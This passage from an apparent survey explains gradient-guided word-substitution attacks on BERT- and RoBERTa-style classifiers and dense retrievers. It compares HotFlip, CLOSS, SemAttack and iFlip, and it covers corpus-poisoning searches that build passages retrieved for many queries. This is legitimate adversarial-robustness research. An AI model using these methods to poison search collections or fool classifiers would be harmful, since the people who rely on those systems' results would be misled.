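Most words have more than one meaning, and PWWS treats the synonyms of every meaning as interchangeable. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, so "commend" is a possible substitute. WordNet also lists "urge" and "advocate" under another meaning of "recommend", and neither fits a film review. Chiang and Lee used a program to identify the meaning of each replaced word in context. Of 26,600 replacements in 4,140 altered stories, only 20% were synonyms for the right meaning,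 while 75% belonged to a different one, an average of nearly five per altered story.

Chiang and Lee also examined the 30 candidates that other methods propose for each word. With counter-fitted vectors, only about one of the 30 was a WordNet synonym under any meaning, and an average of 0.22 were synonyms for the right meaning. Candidates from BERT were worse, averaging 0.08 to 0.14. Between 27 and 29 of the 30 had none of the relations to the original word that Chiang and Lee categorized.

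The percentages are approximate because the program that identified the meanings can make mistakes and WordNet may be incomplete. The standard is also stricter than a sentiment attack needs. "Terrific" is not an exact synonym of "good", but replacing one with the other usually leaves a reviewer's opinion intact. Excluding antonyms is the most important requirement for keeping the sentiment, and the counter-fitted candidates contained none.

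A substitute with the wrong meaning is harder to excuse in news stories, where the facts matter more than the tone. Li and Yang's faster attacks also take their candidates from counter-fitted vectors, so some of the queries they save may be from searches that end in a text with a different meaning.

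## Transformers and retrievers, 2021 to 2026: shortlisting flips and then testing them

The first models attacked with HotFlip processed text one character at a time, so each position had about 80 possible replacements. BERT and RoBERTa process pieces of words, with vocabularies of roughly 30,000 and 50,000 tokens. A 50-token review therefore has 1.5 to 2.5 million possible flips, compared with about 8,000 for a 100-character news story. Each forward and backward pass also takes longer because these models are larger.

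Word pieces also make it harder to produce readable text. Changing one letter can make a word split into different pieces, so a typo may no longer be a single flip. Replacing one piece of a longer word can produce a string that isn't a word. In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) filtered a list of about 500,000 English words down to the roughly 10,000 that a multilingual version of RoBERTa encodes as a single token.

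With millions of flips to compare, the one with the highest first-order estimate is often not the best. Attacks therefore usually shortlist flips by their estimates and then test them by running the model, as HotFlip+ and the search for universal triggers do. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes this as combining the speed of the gradient with the accuracy of checking directly. Some attacks take their shortlist from a language model instead, because it proposes tokens that fit the context.

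### A beam that covers more positions

In *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, Pope and Fern (2021) measured how well HotFlip works on these models. They were looking for counterfactuals, so they dropped the constraints that preserve meaning. TextAttack's version could not handle word pieces, so they wrote their own, which only replaces tokens. They ran it on 1,000 IMDB reviews of up to 100 words and let it change at most 15% of the tokens.

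With a beam of 10, the size Ebrahimi and colleagues had used, HotFlip failed to change RoBERTa's prediction on 37.0% of the reviews. This failure rate is high given that the search could use any token, even if that reversed the review's meaning.

Part of the reason is probably that the beam filled up with near-copies of the same text. Words with similar vectors get similar estimates, so if replacing "superb" with "awful" has the highest estimate, replacing it with "dreadful" or "terrible" is likely to have one almost as high. Flips of the same word may then fill all ten places in the beam. This is less of a problem with characters, since each position has far fewer possible replacements.

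Pope and Fern therefore required the texts made from any one parent text to change different positions, and they widened the beam to 100. With both changes, the failure rate fell to 7.1%. They write that the rule about positions made a substantial difference by itself.

The table compares both versions with Pope and Fern's own method, CLOSS, on RoBERTa. In QNLI, the second dataset, the model predicts whether a passage answers a question.

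| Method | Reviews: failures | Reviews: model queries | QNLI: failures | QNLI: model queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, original settings | 37.0% | 65 | 18.8% | 29 |
| HotFlip, tuned | 7.1% | 305 | 3.4% | 90 |
| CLOSS | 4.2% | 558 | 5.1% | 455 |

### Ranking flips by how well they combine

CLOSS first moves the embedding vectors in small steps towards the desired label, as attacks before HotFlip did. A penalty on the total distance keeps most of the vectors close to where they started. CLOSS then gets candidate tokens for each position by feeding the moved vectors to a language model built on the same transformer, rather than by rounding each vector to the nearest word. After 30 steps, every position has 30 candidates.

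Next, CLOSS uses the gradient to pick out the most important positions and ranks the candidates there by their Shapley value. This measure comes from game theory, where it gives the average amount that a player adds to the groups the player joins. Here the players are flips, and a group L is a set of flips made together. Its value V(L) is how far it moves the model's score towards the other label. Pope and Fern consider only groups of one fixed size, for which they estimate the value of a flip s as

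$$SV(s)=\text{average } V(L)\text{ with } s\;-\;\text{average } V(L)\text{ without } s.$$

The earlier example of "a superb cast, a clever plot, a happy ending" shows why this helps. Replacing "happy" with a neutral word lowers the positive score more than any other single flip, but the best pair leaves it out:

| Words replaced together | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| superb and clever | 0.8 |
| superb and happy | 0.4 |
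| clever and happy | 0.3 |

The Shapley value of replacing "superb" is the average of 0.8 and 0.4, minus 0.3, which is 0.3. For "clever" it is 0.55 − 0.4 = 0.15, and for "happy" it is 0.35 − 0.8 = −0.45. A search that adds flips from the highest value to the lowest starts with "superb" and "clever", the best pair.

Real texts have too many groups to test them all, so CLOSS tests a random sample. Each run of the model tests a whole group, which improves the estimate for every flip in it. If CLOSS keeps p positions with 30 candidates each, there are 30p flips, and each group contains p/2 of them. Testing every flip five times on average, the default, takes 30p × 5 ÷ (p/2) = 300 runs, however long the text is. This is more than half of the 558 queries that CLOSS used per review.

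The extra runs reduced failures on the reviews. When Pope and Fern left out the Shapley values and ranked flips by the gradient at their position, failures rose from 4.2% to 9.4%. In a similar test on BERT, widening the beam did not make up for the missing values, even when the wider beam used more queries. On longer reviews, running more tests per flip reduced the total number of queries because the beam search finished sooner.

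On QNLI, however, tuned HotFlip failed less often than CLOSS and used a fifth as many queries. The QNLI texts are shorter, averaging 37 words compared with 57 for the reviews. Pope and Fern found that changing a few words shared by the question and the passage was often enough to make the model classify the passage as not answering the question. When so few changes are needed, knowing how flips combine probably helps less.

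The clearer advantage of CLOSS is the quality of its texts. It changed 3.1% of the tokens in the average review, compared with 5.1% for tuned HotFlip. Eight people also ranked counterfactuals from three methods by how grammatical they were. The average rank, where 1 is best, was 1.54 for CLOSS, 2.50 for tuned HotFlip, and 1.68 for BERT-Attack, a black-box method that takes its candidates from BERT.

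Pope and Fern looked for the cause of the remaining failures by giving more computation to one part of CLOSS at a time. More accurate Shapley values hardly helped. Longer candidate lists and more positions helped most, which suggests that the needed flips were often missing from the shortlist.

### Rounding to a permitted word

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *SemAttack*, went back to moving vectors and rounding them, but restricted the words that rounding could produce. Before the search, SemAttack lists the permitted replacements for each word. They come from three sources:

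- typos;
- synonyms from WordNet;
- words that BERT represents similarly in context.

For the third source, Wang and colleagues collected up to 100 Wikipedia sentences for each of 22,271 words and stored the vector that BERT gave the word in each sentence. A word's vector depends on the sentence, so its neighbours also change with the sentence. The neighbours of "experienced" include "encountered" when it is a verb and "skilled" when it is an adjective.

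SemAttack then moves all the word vectors of a text at once, using a loss that favours the wrong label and penalises long moves. After every step it replaces each word with the permitted word closest to the moved vector. Most words stay as they are. Because SemAttack chooses every word again at each step, it can undo a replacement that has stopped helping, while HotFlip keeps the flips it has made. The search runs for at most 100 steps.

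The table shows results for a BERT classifier that predicts the star rating of Yelp reviews on a five-point scale. The attacker aimed either for any wrong rating or for the rating at the opposite end of the scale.

| Attack | Candidates per word | Success, any wrong rating | Success, opposite rating | Words changed, any wrong rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | whole vocabulary | 71.5% | 24.0% | 14.9% |
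| SemAttack, typos | 5.0 | 42.4% | 9.3% | 4.7% |
| SemAttack, WordNet | 2.4 | 84.6% | 69.3% | 6.7% |
| SemAttack, BERT's neighbours | 4.5 | 91.3% | 79.7% | 4.7% |
| SemAttack, all three | 11.9 | 97.6% | 93.8% | 4.3% |

With only two or three WordNet synonyms per word, SemAttack did better than HotFlip with the whole vocabulary. HotFlip could have used many of the same synonyms, so its failures probably come from the search rather than a lack of good replacements. Short lists also address one of the old problems with rounding, because a vector doesn't have to move far to reach the next permitted word, and the gradient is more likely to be accurate over that distance.

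Readers could still tell what the altered reviews meant. Asked to choose between the true rating and the attacker's target, they picked the true one for 93.9% of altered reviews and 95.6% of unaltered ones, though the test used only 50 reviews of each kind.

SemAttack may save little computation compared with black-box attacks. Wang and colleagues call it more efficient because it makes fewer than 100 queries per text, while black-box attacks need hundreds. But each SemAttack step includes a backward pass, so 100 steps take about as long as 300 queries.

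### One passage for a search engine, 300,000 tests

Attacks on document retrieval show how long a shortlist-and-test search can take. A dense retriever turns each query and passage into a vector and returns the passages whose vectors have the highest dot product with the query's vector. In a corpus poisoning attack, the attacker adds to the collection a passage built to appear in the results for many queries. As with a universal trigger, the attacker runs the shortlist-and-test search only once to build the passage.

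Researchers had already adapted HotFlip to systems that rank documents with BERT. *BERT Rankers are Brittle* (2022) describes using first-order estimates for the whole vocabulary to find tokens that change a document's position in the ranking.

Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, examined the version of HotFlip that other researchers had used to poison collections. It starts from a random passage and repeats three steps:

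1. Pick one position in the passage at random.
2. Rank the vocabulary at that position by first-order estimate and take the top 150 tokens.
3. Run the retriever with each of the 150 tokens in place, and keep the best one if it makes the passage more similar to a set of training queries.

Su and colleagues ran 2,000 rounds of this search for a 30-token passage, which took up to 300,000 tests. A vocabulary of 32,500 tokens allows about 10¹³⁵ such passages, far too many to test them all.

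As in the search for triggers, almost all of the computation goes into testing the shortlisted flips. Computing the gradients takes only about 2% of the total, so predicting them instead would save very little.

The tests are necessary because the gradient ranks tokens only roughly. Su and colleagues compared its ranking with the true effect of each token and found that the best token ranked first 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. A test of one of the top ten tokens is therefore much more likely to find the best one than a test of a token ranked 11th to 150th.

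Picking positions at random also wastes tests. If none of the 150 tokens helps at one position, the search may pick that position again and repeat the same tests. Random picks take an average of about 120 rounds, or 18,000 tests, to reach all 30 positions. If none of the 30 lists contains an improvement, the search keeps repeating them until it runs out of rounds.

### Spreading the tests over the whole passage

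Su and colleagues' fix also tests 150 candidates per round, starting with the top five tokens at each of the 30 positions, and makes the best flip among them. If none of the 150 helps, the next round tests the tokens ranked sixth to tenth at every position, then the 11th to 15th, and so on. The method therefore never repeats a test before the next improvement, after which it goes back to the top five.

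A comparison on 400 passages included candidate sets from the new method, HotFlip and random selection. The new method's set contained the best candidate more than 85% of the time, and HotFlip's contained it less than 13% of the time.

The table shows how often a single finished passage appeared in the top 20 results for queries the search had not used. The queries come from two datasets, Natural Questions (NQ) and MS MARCO. "Random" means the search tested randomly chosen tokens without using the gradient.

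| Retriever | NQ: random | NQ: HotFlip | NQ: new method | MS MARCO: random | MS MARCO: HotFlip | MS MARCO: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 80.2% | 91.1% | 92.5% | 66.9% | 83.7% | 85.5% |
| Contriever-MS | 32.5% | 58.4% | 63.5% | 14.0% | 22.7% | 24.4% |
| ANCE | 31.0% | 65.7% | 80.9% | 49.4% | 76.2% | 93.6% |
| DPR-mul | 3.7% | 5.4% | 6.9% | 6.4% | 9.9% | 12.8% |
| DPR-nq | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.9% | 5.8% | 5.2% |

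On ANCE, the new method gained 15 points on one dataset and 17 on the other. Its gains on the other retrievers were about five points at most, smaller than the variation between its runs. Su and colleagues compared the candidate sets on Contriever, where the success rate rose by only one or two points. Better candidates at each round don't necessarily lead to a much better passage after 2,000 rounds.

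The success rates also depend on how many passages the attacker's passage competes with. Su and colleagues used random samples of 10,000 passages. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* reports results for the same NQ questions using NQ's collection of about 2.7 million passages. There, a single HotFlip passage reached ANCE's top 20 for only 1.0% of queries, although it was longer and its search ran for more rounds. The gap between 1.0% and 65.7% is probably due mainly to the difference in collection size.

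### Averaging the queries first

The search in the reproduction study built each 50-token passage in up to 5,000 rounds of 100 tests, or at most 500,000 tests. One passage took about four hours on a graphics processor, so a set of 50 took about 200 hours. Most of the time went into calculating the gradient separately for every query in a batch.

The researchers reduced this to 15 minutes by replacing the queries in each batch with their average. Write $q_1$ to $q_N$ for the query vectors and p for the passage vector. Then

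$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} q_n\cdot p=\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} q_n\right)\cdot p.$$

The two sides are equal, so replacing a batch's queries with their average doesn't change the average similarity or its gradient. The attacker can calculate the average query before the search and then needs only one gradient per round, however many queries the batch contains. Few attacks can do this, because it requires the loss to depend on the queries only through a sum of dot products. A classifier's loss on several texts, for example, can't be calculated by averaging the texts before running the model.

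The faster version was about as effective as the original. With 50 passages in the NQ collection, it succeeded on 43.4% of queries against ANCE, compared with 34.5% for the original. With a single passage, its results varied much more between random starting passages. HotFlip was less effective against newer retrievers, and passages built for one retriever rarely worked on another.

Su and colleagues point out that their passages often lack coherent meaning, which makes them easy to filter out. Recent attacks try to produce more natural text while still using the gradient as a guide. *SentAttack* (2026) uses the gradient only to choose among permitted synonyms.

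*SilentRetrieval* (2026) shortlists ten candidates per position and computes each one's exact score. It also penalises text to which GPT-2 assigns a low probability. Because GPT-2 and the retriever split text into different tokens, the attack can only roughly combine their gradients. This approximation affects which candidates reach the shortlist, but the final choice among them uses the exact scores.

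### Finding text that activates part of a model

Interpretability researchers use the same kind of search to learn what a part of a language model responds to. The usual method is to run the model on a large body of text and collect the passages that activate the part most strongly. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, instead build a short text that activates it as strongly as possible. They worked with Gemma 2 2B, an openly available model from Google, and targeted directions in its internal vectors that another network had picked out as likely to have a single meaning. (Researchers have also used gradient searches to find prompts that lead chat models to give a chosen kind of response.)

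Cardoso and colleagues tested how well the gradient ranks tokens for this task. They took texts from earlier searches, tried flips from the top 1,024 tokens by first-order estimate, and recorded which ones raised the activation. Helpful flips were spread almost evenly over the 1,024 ranks, but the largest gains came mostly from those near the top. This fits Su and colleagues' finding that the best token is usually in or near the top ten. Below that, a token's rank barely predicts whether the flip will help.

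Gradient-based shortlists also missed some useful tokens. When Cardoso and colleagues took candidates from the model's next-token predictions, many of the helpful flips had poor first-order estimates. The tokens that the gradient ranked lowest were mostly punctuation and formatting.

The outcome also depended heavily on chance. GCG runs from the same starting text typically ended with activations that differed by about 20% of the highest activation known from ordinary text. Starting from text the model had written gave a better result than starting from random tokens in 62% of cases. An attacker who runs one search and fails therefore learns little about whether a better text exists.

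Cardoso and colleagues developed ADAPT to address each of these problems. It builds its starting texts with a beam search, mixes gradient flips with tokens from the model's predictions, and develops several groups of texts separately so that they don't all become alike. It reached a higher activation than GCG for 70.4% of 486 targets. A run took about 80 seconds on one graphics processor.

### Tweets and translation tests

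Some recent attacks use the gradient only to choose where to make changes. *Breaking BERT* (Subedi, Shah and colleagues, 2025) attacks a BERT classifier that labels tweets as positive, neutral or negative. It ranks the words of a tweet using one forward and one backward pass, averaging the gradients of each word's pieces to get one score per word. For a short tweet, this takes perhaps 10 to 20 fewer queries than deleting each word in turn.

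The attack then goes down the ranking and tests synonyms by running the classifier, skipping any that lower the tweet's automatic similarity score too much. It succeeded on 64.86% of the tweets that the classifier had labelled negative, changing two words on average. This figure overstates how often the label changed, because Subedi and colleagues also counted a tweet as a success if the classifier's confidence in "negative" fell below 50%.

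Some odd replacements passed the similarity check. In one tweet, the attack changed "pretty bad quality" to "awesomely iffy quality". A reader would still take the tweet as a complaint, but "awesomely" would look out of place.

Translation systems now score so highly on standard tests that it is hard to tell them apart, so Kalikman and colleagues used a larger search over flips to make the test texts more difficult. Their loss combines a model that predicts how hard a text is to translate with another that judges whether it is grammatical.

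At each step the search keeps a beam of 50 texts, shortlists 200 flips by gradient and tests about 64 changed versions of each text, or 3,200 in all. To keep the beam varied, it adds 15 randomly chosen texts and leaves a position alone for two steps after changing it. One version of the method then runs a second search to make the text more fluent, using another language model and choosing from about 87,000 tokens.

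The harder texts lowered the average score of three translation systems from 0.93 to 0.82, while paraphrasing the original texts lowered it only to 0.88. The method doesn't have to preserve the meaning, because nobody needs a translation of the original text. In one example, "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" became "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today".

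### Asking a language model for the whole edit

A language model can also rewrite the entire text, which avoids a search over single flips. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) presents iFlip, which prompts a language model for a minimally edited version of a text that should get a different label, then runs the classifier on the result. If the label is still wrong, iFlip gives the language model feedback and prompts it again, up to five times. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of important words or the language model's own written critique.

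The table shows how often BERT classifiers changed their prediction when OLMo2-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, wrote the edits. The first row is FIZLE, an earlier method that prompts the language model only once.

| Method | IMDB | AG's News | SNLI, premise edited | SNLI, hypothesis edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE, one attempt | 58.5% | 30.8% | 30.5% | 40.4% |
| iFlip without feedback | 96.4% | 74.2% | 50.8% | 77.8% |
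| iFlip, randomly chosen words | 97.0% | 79.4% | 67.2% | 76.4% |
| iFlip, classifier's confidence | 96.4% | 78.4% | 66.0% | 82.6% |
| iFlip, written critique | 98.4% | 73.5% | 63.8% | 77.0% |

Most of the improvement seems to come from trying again and stopping at the first success. Even without feedback, iFlip did far better than FIZLE, although differences in the prompts may explain some of the gap. Telling the language model that randomly chosen words were important worked about as well as real feedback.

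Lists of important words based on gradients or similar methods were generally less useful than the other kinds of feedback. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the language model often rephrased whole sentences instead of following the lists. On AG's News, the similarity between edited stories and the originals averaged only about 0.5, where identical texts score 1. The success rates are therefore hard to compare with those of CLOSS, which could change at most 15% of the tokens.

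Wang and colleagues list computation as a limitation. Editing the AG's News texts took 7.3 hours with the classifier's confidence as feedback and 17.9 hours with written critiques. A transformer's computation per token grows roughly in proportion to its number of parameters, and OLMo2-7B has about 64 times as many parameters as BERT-base. Having OLMo2-7B read a text and write a new version of the same length therefore takes about as much computation as running the BERT-base classifier on it 130 times, not counting the instructions in the prompt. By this estimate, four or five attempts would take about as much computation as the 558 queries that CLOSS needed for a short review.
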